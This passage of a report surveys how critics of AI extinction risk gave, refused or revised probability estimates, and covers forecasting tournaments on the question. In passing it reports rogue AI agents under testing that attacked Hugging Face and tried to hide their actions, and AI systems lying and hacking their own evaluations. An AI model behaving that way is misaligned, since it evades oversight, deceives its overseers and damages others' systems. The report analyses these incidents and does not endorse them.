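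A month later, Alexander (2026) answered this kind of charge in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, without naming Ng in particular. He argued that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as concerned. He also pointed out that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in many cases before they worked in the industry. These are good reasons to think that the fear is sincere, but they don't rule out that companies also use it to get the rules they want. Ng could therefore be partly or even entirely right about the lobbying and still be wrong about the danger.

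### All the oxygen in the room

Physicists can calculate, at least roughly, the probability that Booch named in December 2023, that of all the oxygen in his room moving into one corner. A room of 30 cubic metres contains about 1.6 × 10²⁶ oxygen molecules, which move about almost independently of one another. At any moment each has about a one in eight chance of being in a particular eighth of the room, such as the corner by the door. The chance that they are all there at once is

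(1/8)^(1.6 × 10²⁶) ≈ 10^(−1.4 × 10²⁶)

As a decimal, this number has about 140 trillion trillion zeros after the point before any other digit appears. LeCun's 0.01% has three.

Unlike LeCun's asteroid comparison, this one doesn't need a time span. Even if the molecules had rearranged themselves a trillion times a second since the universe began, about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds ago, those chances would remove only about 30 of the zeros in the odds.

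Evidence wouldn't change the estimate much either. If Booch learned something that was a billion times more probable in a world where AI is going to destroy us than in one where it isn't, he should multiply the odds of doom by a billion, which removes only nine of the zeros after the decimal point. Someone who took the comparison literally could watch an AI seize every power station on Earth and still think catastrophe was extremely unlikely.

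Booch presumably meant it as a joke with a serious point, and someone who thinks the risk is one in a thousand could make the same joke. He doesn't appear to have repeated or changed the figure since, so we don't know whether he still holds it. The calculation does show how much his comparison relied on the authority of physics. We know that oxygen won't gather in the corner because physicists have a very well tested theory of gases. We have no comparable theory of what advanced AI will do, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this is a problem for anyone who offers a probability.

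### Three routes to a probability

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) start from the principle that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government wants to stop companies from releasing AI models openly, for example, it owes them an explanation, and a forecaster's estimate of 10% doesn't count as one. The essay argues that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that each fails for AI extinction.

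The most familiar way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. An insurer estimates the chance that a driver will crash from the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. The estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers the insurer counts as similar, but that is precise enough for selling insurance. Political events are harder to estimate this way. No country had left the eurozone before the 2015 Greek crisis, but a forecaster could still look at countries that had withdrawn from other international agreements.

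People have suggested estimating the risk of AI extinction by comparison with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these can be used to predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal considers another comparison, with deaths AI has already caused. A trend line through these deaths would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe today's technology, not the future systems people worry about. Past cases therefore give critics no firmer support than they give pessimists.

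A forecaster can also reason from a model of how the event would happen. In a Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes works out that a man is searching for a jewel inside one of six busts of Napoleon, and can therefore put the chance of catching him at exactly two-thirds. In a real example, astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should occur. They use data from nuclear tests to help estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide.

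No equation describes the technological and political unknowns for AI. Some researchers have used the number of calculations the human brain performs to predict when AI will match people. Narayanan and Kapoor find the assumptions behind those predictions much shakier than the ones behind asteroid estimates. The predictions also don't address loss of control. Bengio derived his estimate of 20% from several other probabilities, but those were themselves judgements, so his estimate is also a judgement rather than the output of a model.

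Narayanan and Kapoor call the remaining source, expert opinion, "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is a months-long tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, in which AI experts and superforecasters tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster said 0.38%. The more worried AI experts gave estimates at least a hundred times higher than those of the less worried superforecasters. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the written reasons, they found speculation that anyone might come up with, such as an AI that cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold.

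### Why a good record doesn't settle it

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that we can't decide which forecasters to trust about rare disasters in the usual way, by looking at how often they have been right.

Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event they are asked about, and those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other never reports less than 1%, even for an event with a one in a million chance. The first is the better forecaster, but how long would it take for their scores to show it?

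Only about 1% of the events have a true probability below 1%, so the two give the same answer to everything else. On the events where they differ, a common scoring method based on logarithms penalises the cautious forecaster by only about 0.01 on average. Over all events, the gap is therefore about

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Luck changes the scores by far more than that. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that a judge would need around a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart with 95% confidence. With the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between forecast and outcome, the judge would need around a trillion.

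A superforecaster's excellent record on elections and wars therefore can't tell us whether 0.38% should really have been 0.0038%. The logarithmic score treats the opposite error very differently. Anyone who says 0%, as Andreessen did, about something that then happens gets an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that uncertain forecasters have an incentive to guess high. (For extinction the incentive is rather theoretical, since nobody would be left to work out the scores.)

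Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that selection bias makes published estimates too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Selection can also work in the other direction, because someone who thinks AI is terribly dangerous may refuse to build it, leaving the industry with people who are less worried. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters might also have reasons to guess too low. They set those reasons aside because the people with high estimates are the ones asking for restrictions and therefore have to justify their numbers.

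That rule makes sense for courts and legislatures deciding what a government may do about AI, but it doesn't show which error is more likely. A reader who wants to know how dangerous AI is has to examine both errors.

### What a rejected policy implies

The most common reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that nobody can avoid estimating the risk, because every policy implies some estimate. Suppose a restriction on AI would cost *C*, a catastrophe would cost *L*, and the restriction would remove a fraction *r* of the risk. It is worth having if the probability of catastrophe, *p*, satisfies

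p > C ÷ (r × L)

Suppose the restriction costs $1 trillion and each of the world's eight billion lives is valued at $1 million, so that the loss *L* is $8,000 trillion. If the restriction removes a tenth of the risk, its benefit exceeds its cost whenever the probability *p* is above 0.125%. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as though the risk were lower than that, even if no minister has ever stated an estimate.

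These invented figures also show what is wrong with the reply. If the restriction would remove only a thousandth of the risk, the threshold rises to 12.5%, and someone with a p(doom) of 10% should also reject it. If the restriction would increase the risk, no value of *p* can justify it. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, so we can't infer their p(doom) from the policies they oppose.

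Narayanan and Kapoor still need to know that restrictions would backfire, and a reader who commented on the essay asked how they could. If forecasts about AI are as unreliable as they say, the reader wrote, the uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that are helpful even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether the policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk is high. This seems right, because a government that prepares only for a small risk has in effect accepted an estimate that the risk is small.

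Another reader pointed out that a p(doom) may or may not include the precautions people are going to take. If we were sure of deflecting any asteroid, the chance of one killing us would be close to zero, but we would still have to deflect any that came. Forecasters can calculate the danger from asteroids as if nobody did anything, but they have no such baseline for AI, because a company that makes its product do what customers ask is already doing some safety work. This is a good objection to using anybody's p(doom) as a guide to policy, including the near-zero ones. LeCun's estimate is low because he expects engineers to take precautions, so it can't be a reason for them not to.

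Narayanan and Kapoor have come close to revealing a number of their own. After Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist with a p(doom) of 15%, they remarked that this was about a thousand times higher than they would be comfortable calling techno-optimist. That puts their threshold for the word at around 0.015%. This is only a definition, and it would be unfair to treat it as their estimate of the risk, since they object to such estimates. But it suggests that they wouldn't regard 1% as reassuring.

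### AI as a normal technology

In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which offers an alternative to arguing about probabilities. The essay describes AI as a transformative technology like electricity or the internet, and contrasts this view with utopian and dystopian visions, which both tend to treat AI as something like a separate species.

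Their argument about the economy depends on how slowly people adopt new inventions. After an AI learns to do something, companies still have to build products around it, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. In a section heading of their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warned that readers who had come round to this view because GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood it. The argument doesn't require AI to be weak, so it has held up better than Pinker's predictions during rapid progress.

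Slow adoption offers less protection against catastrophe because, as Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* in May 2026, an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. They were replying to the writer Derek Thompson, who accepted their economic argument but thought that AI's unpredictable new abilities justified extraordinary measures. They opposed such measures on practical grounds. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas the basic techniques for building AI are widely known and rivals can catch up within months. They would rather strengthen society's defences against specific dangers than try to keep AI from dangerous people.

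In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul that July, Narayanan (2026) said the framework was correct "unless and until" there was some future discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. Amodei would say that this had already begun. Narayanan said people should take the possibility seriously but that he wasn't "particularly losing sleep over it", because nothing that a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. That is a sensible point about jobs, but it doesn't address the damage an AI could do if it escaped from the laboratory.

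### What the rogue agents changed

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing inside OpenAI, so they did their damage before the slow process of adoption had started. Two months later, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) explained what they had got wrong. They had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also given too little weight to how uneven AI's abilities are, and so had underestimated how quickly it could improve in areas such as hacking.

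No other critic discussed so far has listed their own mistakes so plainly. LeCun had the same evidence that companies were careless and treated it as a reason not to worry about AI. Kapoor and Narayanan agree with him that OpenAI's protections were inadequate and that known methods would have prevented the breach, but they don't think controlling agents is a solved problem. They want liability for companies whose agents cause harm, more research into controlling agents as they become more capable, and standards for how AI companies run themselves.

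They also argue that the incidents support their belief in gradual progress, because the rogue agents were discovered while still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reacted fiercely. This is real evidence, since events would have looked very different if the first misbehaving AI had also been competent. But we have seen only clumsy rogue agents partly because we only know about the incidents that somebody noticed, and an agent that was good at hiding its actions wouldn't be among them.

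None of this led Kapoor and Narayanan to offer a probability or to withdraw their objection to other people's. A guide to their most important work, which includes essays as recent as August 2026, still lists their 2024 essay under "Foundational essays".

### Refusing early and withdrawing late

A refusal to give a number can mean different things depending on when it comes. Someone who says 0.1% in 2023 and then calls the question meaningless in late 2026 has probably lost confidence in that estimate, and the refusal hides the change of mind. Someone who objected to the question from the beginning has no earlier estimate to abandon.

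Narayanan and Kapoor are in the second position. They published their objection in July 2024, two years before the Hugging Face breach, and their reasons don't depend on current events. Ng has never given an overall number and still dismisses the question. Booch made his comparison and seems to have added nothing since. So none of them withdrew an estimate after the evidence changed. LeCun came closer than any of them when he said, in an undated remark, that any guess is a wild one, but he then compared the risk with nuclear war.

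Early refusals to estimate the risk can still come close to dismissing it. By demanding a tested model in the Munk Debate, Melanie Mitchell treated an unknown probability as a small one. Narayanan and Kapoor are more careful, but in their 2024 essay they told governments to reject policies that would make sense if the risk were urgent and serious. A minister reading quickly could easily take that as advice to assume the risk isn't urgent and serious.

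Narayanan and Kapoor's refusal to give a probability also makes it hard to tell how much their own view has changed. In September 2026 they reported that they had been wrong about corporate carelessness, the dangers of testing and the speed of progress in hacking. All three mistakes had made AI look safer than it was. If they had published even a rough range in 2024, readers could now see whether those corrections had moved it from 0.01% to 0.02% or from 0.1% to 5%.

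## Gary Marcus and Scott Aaronson: low estimates that changed

Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, Gary Marcus and Scott Aaronson have both given figures, and each man's latest figure is higher than his earlier view. Marcus, who collected GPT-3's blunders with Ernest Davis, is a professor emeritus of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a persistent critic of language models. In the spring of 2025 he considered human extinction by AI "vanishingly unlikely", which amounts to a near-zero estimate. Aaronson, the computer scientist who debated Pinker in 2022, gave a figure of about 2% in 2023, slightly too high to count as near zero.

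### Marcus's 3%

In May 2025 Marcus debated the risk of human extinction with Liron Shapira, a podcast host who thinks doom is likely (Doom Debates, *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira*, 2025). Marcus thought an AI catastrophe was likely but couldn't see one killing everyone. He found most extinction stories contrived, including the one about a paperclip-making machine, and didn't expect AI to become malicious any time soon. He worried more about people misusing AI. He thought someone might make a biological weapon at home and do enormous damage, but he expected others to stop it long before it killed everyone.

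Two months later Marcus published *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*. He put his estimate at "maybe 3%", which he called much higher than a month earlier, though still lower than most people's in the industry. He gave no number for his earlier view in the post.

Marcus changed his estimate because of Elon Musk. On 9 July 2025 Musk's company xAI unveiled Grok 4, and Musk said AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that if it wasn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". At the time, Grok was producing antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, and xAI was struggling to stop it. The company's explanation suggested that three small changes had caused much of the trouble, from which Marcus inferred that xAI made its models behave by trial and error. xAI also seemed to have skipped or botched the safety tests that other developers run before a release. On the morning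 Marcus wrote about this, he read that the US Defense Department had begun using Grok.

Marcus listed eleven things it might take "to really screw up the planet". Nine describe a person and his position, including his influence over governments, devoted followers, desire for military contracts and taste for risk. The other two are that the AI has a lot of power, though it needn't be very smart, and that its owner has poor control over it. Marcus decided that Musk fitted the list.

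So Marcus's estimate rose without any change in his opinion of what AI can do. In the same post he called Grok a long way from human-level intelligence and hardly smart enough to plan the conquest of the world. He imagined a reckless owner who spreads an AI across the planet and then can't control it. That scenario has elements of both AI attacking us by itself and people misusing AI, which Andreessen, Pinker and Ng treat as separate.

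The 3% is hard to square with the rest of what he believes. On his account, the probability of extinction is roughly

P(a reckless person puts AI everywhere) × P(he loses control of it) × P(nobody survives)

A product of probabilities can't be larger than its smallest factor. To reach 3%, Marcus must therefore put the chance that nobody survives at 3% or more, even though human resilience was his main reason for dismissing extinction in May. Robots might explain the change. Musk hopes to build tens of billions of them, and being scattered around the world helps people much less if robots are everywhere too. But Marcus put the chance of even a billion robots this decade near zero, and not much higher for the next.

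The 3% figure may cover more than extinction, since the post begins with humans literally going extinct and ends with an AI that causes "significant harm to the world". But 3% would be a strangely low estimate of significant harm from someone who had recently thought catastrophe likely. He probably meant something in between, and may not have had a precise definition in mind.

The speed of the change is also odd. If his earlier estimate was 0.1%, it rose thirtyfold within days, mainly because of a badly behaved chatbot and some remarks by its owner. Those events were alarming, but they can't have been thirty times as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one that isn't. More plausibly, they drew his attention to a scenario he had neglected, which is a good reason to revise an estimate. That oversight should also worry anyone who reaches a near-zero estimate by rejecting familiar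 scenarios one at a time, because their total omits every scenario they haven't thought of.

### "Not at present nor anytime soon"

Marcus returned to the subject when Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In *Two dire warnings* (2026), he disagreed with Coxon about timing and accused him of exaggerating what AI was likely to do soon, but found Coxon's account of the thinking inside OpenAI and Anthropic disconcerting and plausible. He found the other warning, from the mathematician Terence Tao about what AI might do to mathematics, more compelling.

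Coxon then told the television host Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus replied the next day in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), telling readers not to worry about that scenario. He defended Coxon against false claims about Coxon's career and took Hubinger's public agreement as evidence that people in these companies believe what they say. But he didn't think their expertise in AI gave them much insight into the rest of the world, particularly war.

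Marcus argues that several things would all have to be true before machines killed everyone. The machines would have to be trying to take over, which he doesn't believe, "at least not at present nor anytime soon". They would have to be superintelligent, which he says they aren't yet but presumably will be. People would have to fail to unplug them. Even then, he says, somebody has to explain how a motive and great intelligence would lead to everyone's death, and he has never seen anyone who fears extinction do that with any sophistication. The best attempt he knows is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He praised it as a call to take AI risk seriously but found its account of the extinction itself weak and unconvincing.

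None of this withdraws the 3%. That figure had no deadline, whereas the headline of the September article denies only that AI will kill everyone by 2030. Suppose he meant 3% by 2100 and spread the risk evenly over the 75 years from 2025. The four years to 2030 would then account for

3% × 4/75 = 0.16%

and he could tell a television audience not to worry without changing his mind about the century. The cause is different as well. The machines in his 2025 scenario didn't need to want anything, because the danger came from the man who owned them.

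If anything, his worry about power had grown. In September he complained that investors put in billions more whenever somebody warns that AI will kill us all, so the people giving these warnings have made AI companies richer and more powerful. He wrote that enabling OpenAI and Anthropic might prove to be one of the worst things humanity has ever done. This is much the same fear he had in 2025, but about two companies instead of one man. However, the article's subtitle refers to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies", and "absurd" seems too strong for something with a 3% chance of happening. He may have meant only the stories in which the world ends by 2030.

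Marcus appears to have revised his estimate in July 2025 and answered a narrower question in September 2026. Someone reading only the headlines could easily conclude, wrongly, that he abandoned his scepticism in 2025 and returned to it in 2026.

### How hard it is to kill everybody

Marcus's distinction between catastrophe and extinction deserves more attention than most pessimists give it. He says that humans are genetically diverse, geographically diverse and remarkably resourceful. Because people differ genetically, some will probably resist any given disease. Others live on remote islands or in the far north, and resourceful people find ways to survive conditions that nobody planned for.

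The numbers are on his side, up to a point. A disaster that killed 99.9% of humanity would be the worst event in history by a huge margin, and it would leave about eight million people alive. Suppose the survivors of some disaster live in 100 isolated communities, and each has only a 5% chance of lasting until conditions improve. The chance that every one of them dies out is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

or 0.6%. Even when each community is very likely to fail, humanity probably survives.

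But the calculation assumes that the communities' fates are independent, and whether they are depends on what is killing people. Unlike a virus, an intelligent enemy might look for the communities it missed, and whatever lets it find and destroy one would probably work on the others. This is where Marcus and Yudkowsky really disagree. Marcus is right that extinction is far less likely than catastrophe if AI is dangerous in the way that a pandemic or a nuclear war is. But our being spread out would help much less if AI could become a determined and capable opponent. Marcus's claim that machines aren't trying to take over therefore matters more to his case than the resilience of the species does, and he makes that claim only about the present and the near future.

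The argument also doesn't rule out an existential catastrophe that leaves people alive. Everyone might survive under the permanent control of somebody who owns the machines, and Marcus's eleven conditions describe a person well placed to take that control. His p(doom) in the broader sense could be well above 3%.

### What Aaronson's 2% covered

Aaronson's reputation as an optimist rests on a 2% figure that began as a misunderstanding. Early in 2023, while working on AI safety at OpenAI, he wrote that he might accept as much as a 2% chance of existential catastrophe in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Some readers took this as his estimate of the risk, and the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz asked him why it was so low.

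In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, a March 2023 post, Aaronson replied that the probability depends crucially on how one phrases the question. He gave about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images) would play "a central causal role" in the extinction of humanity, and a similar or even higher chance that it would play a central role in saving humanity.

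In the same post he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century from any cause, including nuclear war and runaway climate change, at "way higher" than 2%. He said he had thought so even before AI. He expected AI to be involved somehow in any such catastrophe, because people would soon be using it for everything, and he imagined the survivors arguing about how much of it had been AI's fault.

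Aaronson's main reason for optimism was that he doubted the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and he said he could accept at most a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". He argued that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to reach them, widening their sympathies and helping to end slavery. He also argued that the more moral side won the Second World War partly because it attracted the better scientists. He thought a superintelligence could master moral philosophy and still care only about paperclips, but that it would take some effort to produce one.

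Aaronson thinks that goals and intelligence are connected, so a brilliant machine will probably pick up some decency. Pinker's hope that such a machine would serve us contentedly depends on the opposite premise, that goals are independent of intelligence. Both arguments are reassuring, but they can't both be right. We can't count on an AI to become wise if Pinker is right, or to stay indifferent to its own freedom if Aaronson is.

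Aaronson admitted that his answer was partly emotional. Other children had bullied him for being clever, and he disliked being asked to fear something because it was smart. This explains his reluctance, but it is not evidence about the size of the risk.

### How 2% lost its definition

Later in March 2023, Scott Alexander wrote a list of estimates, which the SSC Podcast (2023) released as audio. He wrote only that Aaronson "says 2%", and listed 3% for the philosopher William MacAskill and more than 90% for Yudkowsky. He didn't mention extinction, the generative AI race or a central causal role.

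By December, Aaronson was describing the number more narrowly. In *On being wrong about AI*, he said he had once given about 2% to the classic scenario of a superintelligent AI that behaves like the paperclip machine. The March definition would also have covered a nuclear war if the race between AI companies was a central cause. He said he had "a much higher probability" for an existential catastrophe that involved AI in some way.

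He also joked about his method. His friends who worried about AI would think 50% sane, he wrote, and his other friends perhaps 0.1%, so he took the geometric mean:

√(0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.022

The result is about 22 times the lower number and one twenty-second of the higher one, which is why he expected both camps to "sneer at me equally". An ordinary average would have given 25%. Even allowing for the joke, the original 2% seems to have been a rough compromise, so small differences between it and his later figures don't mean much.

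Aaronson's December post was mainly about an older mistake. In 2009 he had told Yudkowsky that, for all he knew, human-level AI might be thousands of years away. He thought he was being humble, but later decided that he had demanded proof from people who predicted dramatic change and not from people who expected things to stay the same. He advised never using "radical ignorance as an excuse to default" to that expectation.

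A reply beneath the post, signed Ernie Davis, shows how easily this happens. Davis admitted that in 2010, 2016 and 2019 he hadn't foreseen the boom in generative AI, and he called his record on all kinds of predictions dismal. He still put the chance that AI would be the primary driver of an apocalypse within 200 years at less than 1%. He then added that his predictions clearly weren't worth much, which would leave him little basis for being more than 99% sure of this one.

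### From 2% to 5–50%

By 2025 Aaronson had changed his mind about some of Yudkowsky's warnings. After reading a draft of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that AI systems had already shown some of the behaviour Yudkowsky had warned about decades earlier, such as lying to people in pursuit of a goal and hacking the tests that measure their performance. He added that AI companies were racing one another and abandoning their safety promises, as Yudkowsky had predicted. Aaronson wrote that he had failed to see this coming and that "the least I can do is update."

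He was still far less confident of doom than the book was. He remained unsure about the orthogonality thesis, which he was about to debate with Soares. He also suspected that practical obstacles would get in the way of one part of the book's story, where an AI releases tiny self-copying machines that consume the surface of the earth within days.

Aaronson's advice to governments had changed more clearly. In 2023 he favoured proceeding with AI research "with extreme caution". In 2025 he was convinced that governments needed to become more cautious, and that citizens should press them if they didn't. Aaronson (2026) announced in February that he would host a talk by Soares at the University of Texas at Austin, so he was at least still listening to people with much higher estimates.

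His estimate on the crowd-edited list is now 5–50%, from an interview in late October 2026. According to the list's notes, the figure depends on the definition of doom and includes "all kinds of scenarios where humans doom themselves" with AI playing a causal role.

Most of the apparent 25-fold rise from 2% to 50% comes from a change in the question. The new range covers roughly the same outcomes that he had already rated "way higher" than 2% in March 2023 and "much higher" in December. He gave no exact figure then, but 20% or 30% would have been consistent with his words, so the upper part of the new range may reflect little or no change in his beliefs.

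If 5%, the lower end, is his estimate under the strictest definition he would accept, then his estimate for an AI like the paperclip machine is no higher than that, because a narrow scenario can't be more probable than a broader one that includes it. His estimate could still be 2%, and at most it has risen by a factor of about two and a half. That isn't a dramatic shift for a number that started as a compromise between two groups of friends, and his 2025 post is better evidence that he changed his mind than the 2026 figure. In this report's terms, he qualified his estimate.

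The wider definition also makes the number less useful for deciding what to do about AI. Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe this century would be 20% without AI and 24% with it. If armies, governments and laboratories all use AI, it will have some causal role in nearly any catastrophe, so the wider definition gives close to 24%. But getting rid of AI would lower the risk by only four percentage points. Aaronson saw this problem in 2023, when he asked whether Facebook had played a critical causal role in Donald Trump's election and concluded that the answer still wasn't obvious.

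### Timothy Gowers reconsiders

Timothy Gowers, a British mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 1998, had worried about climate change rather than AI. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, published on 16 October 2026, he explained why he had begun to reconsider.

He sorts arguments about the subject into layers. The bottom layer holds whatever people first think of, the next holds the common replies, the one above holds the replies to those, and so on. He finds it disheartening when people who deny climate change repeat a bottom-layer argument whose answer anyone could look up in two seconds. He admits that his own arguments against extinction risk were of the same kind until recently.

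His main argument was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. Andreessen's estimate of zero rests on much the same idea. The reply about chess programs belongs to Gowers's second layer. Gowers made the argument to Yudkowsky in a three-hour recorded conversation in January 2025. The recording never appeared, and he suspects this was partly because he had little to say that was new to Yudkowsky.

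The prompt to think harder came from another mathematician. In the summer of 2026 Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. He then founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and asked Gowers to join its scientific advisory panel. Gowers agreed, although he was neither an expert nor as worried as Tsimerman, because he didn't know how worried he ought to be and the stakes were so high. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he reasoned, they would save more than eight million lives on average. (This works if he means 0.1 percentage points. A reduction of one part in a thousand in a 3% risk would save about 240,000, which would still be worth doing.)

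He had been deliberately avoiding the subject. He was afraid that if he came to believe in, say, a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he would have to do something about it or be unable to look his young grandson in the face. He compares this to refusing years earlier to read the philosopher Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after somebody told him that nobody could read it and go on eating meat.

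Few people with low estimates admit to avoiding the arguments, though it may be common. Someone who avoids them will keep the same opinion whatever happens, and others can't easily tell that person from one who has weighed the new evidence and found it weak. Even Gowers, who followed AI closely enough to have debated Yudkowsky about it, had been too lazy, in his words, to read about the Hugging Face breach in any detail, and so had missed some of its more disturbing aspects.

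When Aaronson finally read the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, he finished it within a day and thought it better than the reviews had led him to expect. He also discusses a paper in which Tsimerman and Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, try to classify the ways AI might kill everyone and give example scenarios for each class. Marcus had complained a month earlier that nobody worried about extinction had seriously explained how it would happen. The paper is at least an attempt at such an explanation, though Marcus might not think much of its scenarios.

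Gowers has given up the arguments that supported his old view, but he has not settled on a new one or become a pessimist. The old view was never more precise than a ranking, with climate change above AI. He now describes himself as "far too uncertain" to persuade anybody that a particular view of the risk is correct. His essay is for people who think as he did a little while ago. He wants those who dismiss extinction for bottom-layer reasons to learn that answers to those reasons exist, and that they need to respond to them.

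## Surveys and forecasting panels that asked the question more than once

Aaronson was answering different questions when he gave his estimates of 2% and 5–50%, and so were other critics in much of what they told journalists between 2023 and 2026. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking the same people twice, using the same definition of catastrophe and the same deadline. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict events, did this with a small group of sceptics in 2023. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked thousands of AI researchers nearly identical questions, but it recruits a new sample each time.

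The participants' answers show what happens to near-zero estimates when people have to study the case against them. Most participants are anonymous, so we can't infer from these answers what LeCun or Pinker now believes.

### The 2022 tournament

The Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Hadshar, who wrote up some of the results with the Institute, counts 169 forecasters. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI or on other threats to humanity.

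Everyone first forecast alone, so the organisers had a record of what each person thought before any discussion. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts into separate online groups, before the two sides tried to persuade each other. They rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

The tournament produced the medians that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust, which were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts for extinction from AI by 2100. The superforecasters put the probability of AI extinction by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the two groups' medians were 2.13% and 12%, respectively. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause such a catastrophe.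 LeCun's remark that AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" implies a much wider gap.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament as the gold standard for forecasts of biological catastrophes, but warns that the forecasts aren't necessarily correct. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament's 59 questions, or perhaps an hour on each. Scott Alexander suspected that many had never properly encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that a few months of discussing them alongside so many other topics wasn't enough to absorb them.

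Some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts can now be checked, and in these both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. It happened in July 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports more broadly that superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that then occurred, and experts 24.6%.

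That record is a reason to trust the superforecasters less on the speed of AI progress. It doesn't show that they are wrong about extinction, which also depends on what people do with capable AI. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute says it hopes to learn, as the 2030 questions resolve, whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold systematically different views about existential risk.

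### Eight weeks of argument

The Institute's next project, which ran through April and May 2023, gave the sceptics much more time on AI alone. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

The eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. For the other eleven participants, the Institute chose people it expected to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of them, and the Institute found others through a wider search. Because the Institute selected people with opposing views, the size of the gap between the two groups is not evidence of how opinion is distributed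 in general.

The sceptics read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays in which Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, argues that AI could decide humanity's long-term future. Most also attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and each had to summarise the other's view before they looked for the source of their disagreement. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

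| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after eight weeks | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
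| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The sceptics hardly changed their estimates. Five raised them, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. The median rose slightly, while the mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. Ignorance of the other side's case is a poor explanation for how little they changed, because both groups could summarise each other's arguments well by the end.

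Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the sceptics had little to do with it. Three of the six pointed to how governments and the public reacted to AI after the release of GPT-4. One of them, who had come down from 60% to 30%, was less worried after a public statement by most of the leading figures, presumably the Statement on AI Risk, because it suggested that people would act.

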